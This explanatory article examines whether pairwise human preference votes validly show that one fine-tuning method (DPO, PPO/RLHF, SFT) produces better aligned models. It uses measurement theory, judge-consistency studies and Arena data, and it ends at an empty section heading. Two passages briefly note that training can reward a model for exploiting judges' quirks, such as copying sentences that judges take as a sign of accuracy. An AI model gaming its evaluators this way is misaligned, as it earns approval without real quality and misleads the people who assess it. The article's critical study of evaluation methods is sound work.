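# Validity of human preference benchmarks for comparing language model fine-tuning methods

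## How pairwise human judgements are used to compare fine-tuning methods

A human preference benchmark compares language models by vote. People read two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a stated opponent. Researchers have used win rates since at least 2019 to decide which of two training methods works better, and they often describe the winning model as better aligned, meaning roughly that it does more of what people want from it. Inferring better alignment from a win rate takes several steps of reasoning, any of which can fail.

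### Three ways to fine-tune a language model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. The model learns from good and bad writing alike, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of why this is a problem. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes without making them, and a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold without repeating it in half of its answers. Developers address this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data to shift its answers in the direction they want. A fine-tuning method is a particular procedure for doing this.

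Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Developers collect prompts with such answers, often written by people, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. A common early test bed was the TL;DR task, in which a model writes a short summary of a post on the forum site Reddit. (TL;DR stands for "too long; didn't read", the tag Reddit users put before summaries of their own posts.) For this task, the SFT examples are posts with summaries written by people. The drawback of SFT is that somebody has to write the good answers, and most people find it easier to say which of two summaries is better than to write an excellent one.

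Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using human choices between answers. The model, which has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), writes several answers to each of many prompts, and human judges pick the answer they prefer. From these choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. Developers usually relate rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm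 adjusts the language model in small steps towards answers with higher scores. In early RLHF that algorithm was most often proximal policy optimization (PPO).

When developers fine-tune a model with PPO, they subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model's scores mean little for answers very different from those it was trained on.

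Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same sort of preference pairs and in theory has the same goal, but it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known result that, for any reward r, the model that best balances reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β). It follows that an answer's reward equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the answer's probability under the fine-tuned model and π_ref its probability under the starting model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and the language model can serve as its own reward model. DPO puts β · log(π/π_ref) into the formula in place of the reward and adjusts the language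 model to make the judges' recorded choices probable. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

PPO and DPO have the same optimal model in theory, but this doesn't determine the result of a real training run, which uses a limited set of preference pairs and an imperfect optimiser. Researchers therefore have to train a model with each method and compare the answers.

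### Votes as training data and votes as a test

RLHF and DPO use human judgements as training data, and researchers later collect more of them to test the trained model. In both cases people choose between answers to a prompt, but the training judgements define what the algorithm optimises for, while the test judgements are supposed to be evidence of how good the result is. That evidence is weaker when the same people provided the training judgements.

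Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, gave an early warning about using the same judges for training and evaluation. They hired judges through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, trained their models on those judges' choices, and used the same pool for the final evaluation, an arrangement they called "perilous". A win in such a test shows that the reward model and the language model have fitted the judges, but not whether the judges' choices capture what anybody cares about. Training can also reward the model for exploiting quirks in how the judges work. For example, their summarisation models mostly learned to copy whole sentences, possibly because some judges treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. As a partial remedy, they printed samples so that readers could form their own opinion.

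In the same project, Ziegler and colleagues tracked progress during training by collecting votes that compared the current model with the original. They saw no harm in later adding these votes to the reward model's training set, since the votes had served only to evaluate the model at that point. This is a reasonable way to save money on judges, but it also shows how easily the same votes end up being used both to train a model and to evaluate it.

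Suppose the judges prefer a confident tone. The reward model learns this preference, the language model becomes more confident, and the same judges then vote for it. The win rate rises whether or not the answers have improved. Using new judges for the test removes only the biases specific to the first group. If most readers like a confident tone, the new judges will too.

### One comparison from start to finish

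Researchers ask judges to compare outputs rather than score them mainly because people find scoring harder. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that judges struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when giving absolute scores. Experiments on artificial tasks also suggested that comparisons were almost as useful for training as scores.

Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 human study comparing DPO with PPO on the TL;DR task is a good example of pairwise comparison because it is small and clearly described.

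The prompts were Reddit posts from the test portion of the TL;DR dataset. Both models had started from the same SFT model, a version of the open model GPT-J, and each summarized every post. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next word, and at higher values it takes less probable ones more often. The PPO model wrote its summaries at temperature 0, its best setting, and the DPO model wrote its summaries at 0.25.

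Each judge then saw a post with two summaries under it, labelled only A and B, and answered which one "does a better job of summarizing the most important points" in the post. Judges could also answer "I can't tell", but the instructions asked them to do so rarely, if at all. In the item that Rafailov and colleagues reproduce, a woman complains that her boyfriend of four years fills a room with toys and video games, and asks how to bring it up. Both summaries convey this, but summary A adds that he is 30 years old, which does not appear in the post as the survey displayed it. The judge had to decide how much that mattered, but the survey recorded only the answer they chose, not their reasons.

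Researchers normally hide which model wrote each answer and shuffle the order of the answers, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their final evaluations. Hiding the names prevents judges' opinions of a method from influencing their votes, and shuffling prevents a habit of picking the first answer from favouring either method.

Rafailov and colleagues drew 150 pairs of DPO and PPO summaries and assigned two judges to each, for a planned 300 judgements. One volunteer did not respond in time, and they received 275. They dropped the "can't tell" answers, about 1% of the total, and their results table lists 272 judgements. DPO won 58% of these, or about 158 votes to 114, with a margin of error of about six points either way if the votes are treated as independent.

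The same study set two other kinds of summary against PPO at temperature 0:

| Summaries compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Pairs | Judges per pair | Judgements counted | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 150 | 2 | 272 | 58% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 125 | 1 | 122 | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 100 | 2 | 199 | 17% |

The bottom row compares a fine-tuning method with itself, with only the temperature changed. The gap is far wider than the one between DPO and PPO.

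The judges in Rafailov and colleagues' study were 25 unpaid volunteers. They were Stanford students, with some recent graduates and visitors, nearly all from science and engineering and most of those from computer science. Each completed 25 comparisons, so the 275 judgements behind the best-known human result in favour of DPO over PPO seem to come from about eleven people. The preferences used to train the models came from different people, in an earlier summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, so the study avoids the most direct form of the circularity that worried Ziegler and colleagues.

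Rafailov and colleagues ran the study to check whether GPT-4 could stand in for human judges, not to settle which method is better. Most of their evidence for DPO comes from GPT-4's verdicts and from an experiment in which a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. However, they do cite the 58% as a head-to-head result, and in their abstract they write that DPO can make models "align with human preferences as well as or better than existing methods".

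### The same design in 2026

Studies based on pairwise human judgements have changed little since 2023. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a new kind of reward had improved a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly through automatic scoring. As a check, the researchers drew 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks of writing and general assistance, and collected the model's answers from before and after training. Three judges then compared the 150 pairs, with the labels hidden and the order shuffled. The judges were ordinary users without special expertise, recruited internally and unpaid. By majority vote, the trained model won 76 pairs (50.7%), tied 61 (40.7%) and lost 13 (8.7%).

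This evaluation compared a model with its earlier state, so it is evidence about whether the training helped, but not about whether another method would have helped more. Weng and colleagues rightly describe it as a diagnostic check that is too small to support firm conclusions.

Comparing it with the DPO study also shows how much results depend on small design choices. The Stanford volunteers in the DPO study declined to choose about 1% of the time, while the three judges in 2026 each called ties on 34% to 47% of pairs. The tasks and models differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the instructions, since the DPO survey discouraged ties and the later one offered them as an ordinary answer. The way ties are counted also matters. If Weng and colleagues had dropped ties, as Rafailov and colleagues did, they could have reported a win rate of 85% from the same votes.

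Public voting sites collect many more judgements. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where a visitor enters any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie before learning which models they were. The site pools the votes and fits a Bradley-Terry-style score to each model, so it can rank models that have rarely or never been compared directly. Unlike studies such as the DPO one, Arena takes its prompts and votes from whoever visits, which gives variety but no defined population. It also compares finished products from different companies, which differ in data, size and training, so a higher rank shows which model visitors prefer but gives very little evidence about which fine-tuning method is responsible.

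In interviews for *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), eight computer science researchers consistently preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed test questions, though they distrusted leaderboards in general. This suggests that researchers find human votes more persuasive, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small and recruited through one university department and earlier participants' acquaintances. Five of the eight had barely heard of such leaderboards before.

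### Validity, reliability and constructs

Long before language models existed, psychologists building intelligence and personality tests found that a score may not measure what it is meant to. Their terms for this problem also apply well to human preference benchmarks.

A construct is a quality that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, applied the term to people's traits, such as proneness to anxiety. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to the capabilities of language models and contrasts a construct with a person's height, which one can measure directly. Helpfulness and alignment are both constructs.

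Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, for instance by showing the same two summaries to the same judge a week later. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score for its intended use. This definition follows the US professional standards for educational and psychological testing, and Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, treats it as a consensus that emerged from a century of disagreement. A reliable measurement can easily be invalid. For example, judges who always picked the longer summary would be perfectly reliable, but their votes would be poor evidence about which summary was more accurate.

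DPO's summaries won 58% of 272 votes. Validity becomes an issue when this result is offered as evidence that DPO produces better aligned models, because that claim has rival explanations. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the problem with a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation alone can be disputed only over how the researchers took their sample. But if someone cites it as evidence that the test measures anxiety proneness, it matters that the test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students may sweat when they fail. Choosing between these interpretations requires further evidence, such as whether the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and whether they are unrelated to social class and career aims.

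Samuel Messick argued in 1995 that validity is a single overall judgement about what scores mean and how people use them. According to the summary of his view in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026), the evidence for this judgement includes the content of the test, how people arrive at their responses, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using them. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a working method. The method is to write out the argument from the responses to the conclusion, including every inference and assumption, and then assess how plausible each one is, since strong evidence for one step does not make up for weak evidence for another.

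In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish claims about a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from claims about a construct. In their example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The wider the gap between what researchers measure and what they assert, the more evidence the assertion needs. A benchmark that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

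In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only about 13% of the benchmarks used human ratings even in part, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. Of the benchmarks that defined their target, nearly half used a definition that is open to dispute. Bean and colleagues note that this was frequent among alignment benchmarks, which have targets such as harmlessness.

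### The argument from a vote to alignment

Kane's method requires writing out the whole argument. The argument from a preference count to a claim about alignment has seven premises, given here with the DPO study as the example.

1. A vote records a stable judgement. A volunteer who chose summary A would mostly choose it again on another day, and did not pick it out of fatigue or because it came first.
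2. The votes establish a difference between the two sets of answers. A lead of 158 to 114 reflects the summaries, and would probably not vanish with another draw of posts and volunteers.
3. The fine-tuning method caused the difference. DPO's summaries won because of DPO, and not because of the temperature setting or the care that went into tuning each method.
4. The difference holds on other tasks. A method that writes better summaries of Reddit posts also gives better medical explanations, code or refusals.
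5. The difference holds for other judges. People outside a circle of Stanford computer scientists would choose the same way.
6. Preferred answers are better answers. Judges can see what makes a summary good, and errors that they miss are too rare or too slight to matter.
7. Better answers show a better aligned system. A model that produces them can also be relied on to do what people intend in situations that the test never touched.

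Few researchers would accept all seven premises as stated, but many uses of a preference count don't require them all. A company that wants to summarise forum posts for an audience much like the volunteers needs only the first three, and the third matters little if the company plans to use the two models exactly as tested. The general claim that DPO aligns models better than PPO requires all seven, and each must be quite secure. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that the conclusion follows from the votes would be about 48%.

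Even a good study supports a premise only if it concerns the same answers, judges and conditions as that premise, or if someone gives a reason why its finding carries over. Reynolds gives a legal example in which a benchmark may support a claim about how a model answers set questions, and a law firm may show that its lawyers do well on its own cases with an AI tool, without the first result supporting the second. Similarly, evidence that crowd workers and experts agree about chatbot answers does not establish that Stanford volunteers and other readers agree about summaries.

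Reynolds also observes that the easiest way to hide such a gap is to use one broad noun on both sides of it. "Alignment" can be used this way. When Rafailov and colleagues write about aligning a model with human preferences, they mean that people choose its answers more often, and the 58% is direct but modest evidence for that. People who worry about AI safety use the same word for a system that does what its users and overseers intend, including when nobody is comparing its answers. A reader who confuses the two meanings accepts all seven premises without examining them.

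## What a single preference vote records

The argument from votes to alignment first assumes that a vote records a stable judgement. Psychologists and opinion researchers have tested the equivalent assumption about surveys since the 1960s, and their results cast doubt on it. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies that research to the human judgements behind RLHF, although most of its own data are scores rather than votes.

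### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a judge picks summary A over summary B. Four different explanations would produce the same data. The simplest is that the judge has a settled preference for summaries that mention every important fact. A mentions more of them, and the judge would choose it again next month or in a survey with different wording.

The judge may have constructed the preference while voting, from whatever stood out. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic evidence for this in 1971. Many people in their experiments chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the gamble they had turned down. Choosing and pricing would give the same order if people were reporting a preference they already had. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ordering in mind and build one while they answer.

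A judge may also have no opinion and vote anyway. Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes" in 1964, after comparing survey respondents' answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many respondents on many issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero. People with no view still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Finally, the vote may be an artefact of wording or order. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked people which was best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choice by differences that did not exist.

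Non-attitudes pull a win rate towards 50% and hide a real difference, because judges who choose at random favour neither model. Constructed preferences and artefacts can also favour one side. If judges happen to notice length most, the method that produces longer summaries gains votes, and collecting more votes won't remove its advantage.

### Consistency checks on PRISM and PluriHarms

A single judgment can't show which of the four it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for judges who had answered nearly the same question twice. In PRISM, people talked with language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They saw only the prompts, without any model answers.

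When the same judge in PRISM scored nearly identical prompts and answers, the scores differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of pairs. (The rate in an appendix is near 55%, but pairs there seem to be matched on the prompt alone, and a judge can have good reason to score two different answers differently.) Ghafouri and colleagues then looked only at the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and found an average difference of 35 points.

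They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. For example, one judge scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were constructed preferences. In one of these, a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model got scores of 87 and 54, and a judge could see that reply as balanced one day and evasive the next. In four cases the judge had apparently misread something, and in one the judge seemed to have a real but unsettled view.

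This classification is highly interpretive. Ghafouri and colleagues called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it, so, as one would expect, every inconsistency over greetings ended up in that group. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the 57% is not an estimate of the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes.

PluriHarms instead tested the effect of wording, by comparing each judge's scores on three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. The two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One judge gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Large gaps were much rarer (5%) on a harmless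 pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. All these judges had passed attention checks. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so perhaps many judges saw a real difference between them.

### Do inconsistent judges change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that judges' inconsistency changes a group's verdict. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms judges gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. They write that when small panels vote, filtering out inconsistent judges flips the majority label between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

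The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. The 18.6% figure for flipped labels appears to be the sum of two lower figures in the appendix. In simulated panels of five, the majority changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 prompts (7%) when only the less consistent half did.

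No judge in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how widely a judge's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of that judge's scores. A judge who rates some privacy prompts harmless and others dangerous therefore looks inconsistent, while one who rates them all dangerous looks consistent. That could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Li and colleagues had also chosen mostly borderline prompts, on which a majority flips easily. The result is therefore decent evidence that the choice of judges matters for borderline harm labels, but weaker evidence that unstable judges are the cause.

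Ghafouri and colleagues still accept the usual reading of a vote as a reasonable approximation when judges understand the criterion in the same way, their views last, and the survey doesn't distort those views. Votes between responses that clearly differ in quality probably come closest to meeting these conditions. The judges whose scores changed by 100 points on reworded prompts had still distinguished the unambiguous cases.

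### From scores to choices

A judge who scores two answers 70 and 60 today, and 50 and 40 next week, still prefers the first answer. Scores can change a lot without changing any votes, so the PRISM and PluriHarms results probably overstate the problem for pairwise benchmarks.

Direct evidence on repeated choices is scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so random guessing would not give exactly 50%.

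The 68% agreement rate could come from judges behaving in very different ways, and repeating each comparison only once can't distinguish between them. If every judge has a settled preference about every pair and each vote matches it 80% of the time, two votes will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. They will also agree 68% of the time if judges always vote the same way on 36% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 64%.

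In either case, purely random instability makes a benchmark less sensitive but does not create a winner. In the first picture, if one vote in five went against the judge's settled preference, DPO's 58% against PPO would correspond to about 63% of settled preferences. This is only an illustration, because the error rate comes from ten people doing a different task. Rafailov and colleagues reported no repeated comparisons, and adding them would have burdened the volunteers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items to estimate one judge's consistency, and each Stanford volunteer made only 25 comparisons. In a large commercial project, repeating about 5% of items adds only about 5% to the cost.

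Wu's experiment tested whether judges notice when somebody changes their vote. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers, then explained their choice on a second page. In 200 trials, the second page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. The judges missed the swap in 91% of these trials. One judge picked an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the specific and accurate information in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. Wu takes this as evidence that elicitation shapes preferences. It shows that judges' stated reasons are poor evidence of why they voted as they did. It doesn't show that the votes were arbitrary, because the judges cast them before the swap and Wu didn't ask them to vote again.

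The order of the answers seems to matter less than the stockings experiment might suggest. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected judgements on answers in ten Indian languages and showed a tenth of the pairs again with the answers swapped. The human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports no bias towards either position. In a larger dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that judges favoured the second answer on 41.6% of tasks and the first on 36.5%, though they note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Shuffling the order deals with any remaining bias.

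Shuffling does not correct for the wording of the question, which every judge sees. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment on paired choices that changed only the question. When the question was worded to suit a particular theory of how people choose, a system trained on the answers learned near-optimal behaviour more often than with a neutral question. A benchmark's question can influence its result in the same way. If the DPO survey had asked which summary was more accurate, the win rate might have been different.

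### Agreement between judges

Most studies report how often two judges agree with each other and never repeat a comparison with the same judge. The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two judges make the same choice. Published figures for language model comparisons are mostly between 65% and 87%. The table includes figures from the 2020 summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues, InstructGPT (OpenAI's 2022 project that used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions), and two matchups in the DPO study.

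| What the judges compared | Judges | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, DPO against PPO | Stanford volunteers | 65% |
| Reddit summaries, PPO at temperature 0 against PPO at temperature 1 | Stanford volunteers | 87% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 project | Researchers on the project | 73% |
| Answers to varied instructions, InstructGPT | Judges who also supplied training data | 72.6% |
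| Answers to varied instructions, InstructGPT | Judges who did not | 77.3% |

The 65% and the 87% in this table come from the same pool of volunteers doing the same task, so the table should not be read as a ranking of judges. The rates differ because PPO's summaries at temperature 1 were much worse than its summaries at temperature 0, while DPO's and PPO's best summaries were close in quality. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes the same pattern in the 2020 data. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where one fine-tuned model had written both summaries, and about 80% on the easiest, where a model had written one and a person the other. Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the pairs, perhaps because they pointed out things the others had missed, or because some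 of them gave way.

Gooding and Mansoor also show two pairs of summaries that each received votes from 22 judges. The vote on one pair was 22 to 0, and the losing summary was garbled and left out that the married man in the story had separated from his wife. The vote on the other pair, about a road trip across the United States, was 11 to 11. An even split could mean that the judges were guessing or that half of them firmly preferred each summary, and only repeated votes from the same judges could distinguish the two.

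Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance. Two people flipping coins agree half the time, and more often if both coins favour the same side. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often two judges would agree if each picked each option as often as before but chose independently on each item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

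After this correction, agreement in the DPO study looks weaker. Summaries at temperature 0 beat those at temperature 1 in 83% of votes, so two judges who each chose temperature 0 at that rate would agree 72% of the time even if their choices on individual posts were unrelated. The observed agreement of 87% therefore gives a kappa of about 0.54. For DPO against PPO, expected agreement is 51% and kappa is low, at about 0.28, so one volunteer's choice on a given post was a poor predictor of another's.

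*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use what they know about a user, provides an extreme example. Two people checked whether 400 test requests were answerable. One rejected three and the other rejected six. They agreed on 391 of the 400, or nearly 98%, but kappa is almost zero because they never rejected the same request. The 98% agreement is therefore nearly meaningless if the check is meant to catch faulty requests.

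Researchers can also raise measured agreement by discarding votes and pairs on which people disagree. Wang and colleagues collected up to five votes per pair and found a kappa of 0.489, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. They then kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped pairs where even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. This is a reasonable way to prepare training data, but the final figure measures agreement only on the remaining pairs and is little guide to how well people agree on ordinary ones.

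People can honestly agree at a high rate because they share an error. In the stockings experiment, people strongly tended to make the same choice among identical goods because they shared a habit.

### Different meanings of "helpful"

Two judges can each be perfectly consistent and still interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one judge may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Asked to compare replies to somebody who has just lost a job, the first might always choose the reply with the most facts about unemployment benefits, and the second the kindest one. Repeating the comparisons would not reveal this difference, because each judge would vote the same way again. Their disagreement could look like a conflict of values even if they agreed completely about which reply was kinder and which had more facts.

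If 60% of judges favour model A's replies as more helpful, that win rate combines several qualities, weighted by how many judges had each one in mind. A different mix of judges could reverse the result even if no judge changed their opinion.

Better instructions help only partly, because a definition of "helpful" such as "assists the user" also needs interpreting. Rewording can even reduce agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, although the judges confirmed that the task was the same. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking about specific qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, separately and interviewing some judges about how they understood the question. The wording of the DPO survey was fairly good in this respect, since "the most important points" of a post is narrower than "helpful".

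### Rising standards on Arena

Judges' standards can also change over months and years. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using data from Arena, a public site where visitors can also vote that "both are bad". They used 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed, so any trend in the votes on a pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

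When the same two unchanged models were compared over time, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share was higher in 2024 than in 2023 for all fourteen pairs compared often in both years. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among votes from the same network address, which Chen and colleagues use to identify a returning voter, so the arrival of pickier voters probably doesn't explain the whole rise. New visitors who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the trend. The most likely explanation is that people got used to better models and judged more strictly, though the data can't be used to tell whether they expected more or noticed more flaws.

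Their choices between the two answers were much more stable. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of about two points either way over the whole period). It had fallen by as much as nine points during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, so stability is well established only for those months of 2024. The share is also an average over many pairs, and some could have shifted in opposite directions.

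The Arena average can stay steady even if people reverse a third of their choices within three days, as long as the reversals go both ways at a constant rate. Chen and colleagues explain the contrast by suggesting that a voter who calls both answers bad compares them with a remembered standard, which shifts as models improve, whereas a voter who picks the better answer only has to compare the two on the screen.

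Relative verdicts therefore stay valid longer than absolute ones. DPO's 58% against PPO would probably change little if similar volunteers judged the same summaries today, whereas a 2023 finding that most of the summaries were good enough would need rechecking. Researchers who want absolute verdicts can correct for the drift by keeping some unchanged models in the test. Chen and colleagues did this for eighteen models. For each model, they subtracted the monthly changes measured on pairs that did not include it, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

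## From votes to a winner

DPO's lead of 158 votes to 114 is evidence about the two methods only if it comes from the summaries rather than from chance in which posts and volunteers were included in the study. This is the second premise of the argument from votes to alignment. Testing it is mostly arithmetic, but the usual calculation treats votes as more independent than they are. Rankings of many models add a problem that a single comparison doesn't have.

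### What a win rate depends on

Model A's true win rate against an opponent is the probability that a judge prefers A's answer, averaged over the prompts, the judge population, and the answers that the two models might write. The share of votes A gets in a study estimates this average. A win rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the opponent, the prompts and the judges.

Rafailov and colleagues provide an example from comparisons judged by GPT-4. A model trained with DPO wrote summaries of Reddit posts that beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, but its summaries of news articles did so only 36% of the time. The model probably summarised news less well because it had trained on Reddit posts, but the people who summarise news articles may also be better at it than Reddit users. PPO's win rate fell from 57% to 26%, so DPO stayed ahead of PPO even though the human-written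 news summaries usually beat both.

The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. In the 2026 study of prompt-level rewards, it was 51%, but it would have been 71% if each tie had counted as half a win and 85% if ties had been dropped. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes the half-win rule as a common heuristic and also uses the Davidson model, which treats a tie as a possible outcome with its own probability. Arena has in effect used the half-win rule, by counting each tie as one win and one loss and each decided vote twice.

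Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. In three sets of Arena votes, 30–40% of the votes were ties, and ties were almost unrelated to how close the two models' ratings were. They depended more on the prompt, and were 37% more likely on the prompts GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. Rating systems that ignored ties also predicted later votes better, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms on average.

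This is a fair reason to leave ties out when ranking models by ability, but a worse one when telling users what they would gain by switching. If two models do equally well on the easy questions that people mostly ask, most people would gain little, and an 85% win rate that leaves out ties doesn't show that. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately is easy and lets readers apply whichever rule they need.

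### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a win rate is in one sense the only legitimate summary of preference data. They propose two conditions that any model evaluation based on preference data alone must satisfy.

Zhang and Ranganath's first condition is that, with one prompt and one fixed answer from each side, a model's evaluation must go up whenever judges become more likely to prefer its answer. Their second condition is about averaging. If a model gives one kind of answer 70% of the time and another kind 30% of the time, its evaluation must be the average of the evaluations of the two kinds, weighted 70 to 30. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Without this condition, a model could be rated highly for answers it almost never gives. Zhang and Ranganath show that only a win rate against a stated opponent,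 or a close variant of it, meets both conditions. Some other popular measures fail, including one that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in a stored dataset, even though the model might never write either answer.

The conditions allow averaging any increasing function of the preference probability instead of the probability itself, and different functions can rank two methods differently. Suppose judges prefer method A to some baseline 60% of the time on every prompt. They prefer method B to the baseline 99% of the time on a quarter of prompts and 45% of the time on the rest. The plain win rates are 60% for A and 58.5% for B. Averaging the logarithm of the odds puts B far ahead (1.00 against 0.41), because it gives near-unanimous wins much more weight. Average reward, which RLHF maximises, is a log-odds measure of this kind if the Bradley-Terry model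 holds. Preference data can't determine which function is right, because that depends on how much a near-certain win on a few prompts is worth.

A win rate shows which model wins, but it is a poor guide to how much better the winner is. If two models wrote identical summaries except that one always made a single spelling mistake, the other might win nearly every vote, though hardly anyone would pay for the improvement. A win rate also doesn't show why a model wins. DPO's 58% could come from better coverage of the posts, shorter sentences or a friendlier tone. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem also assumes that preferences are the only evidence available. Someone who can check the summaries for errors has other evidence, and the theorem gives no reason to ignore it.

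### Bradley-Terry scores

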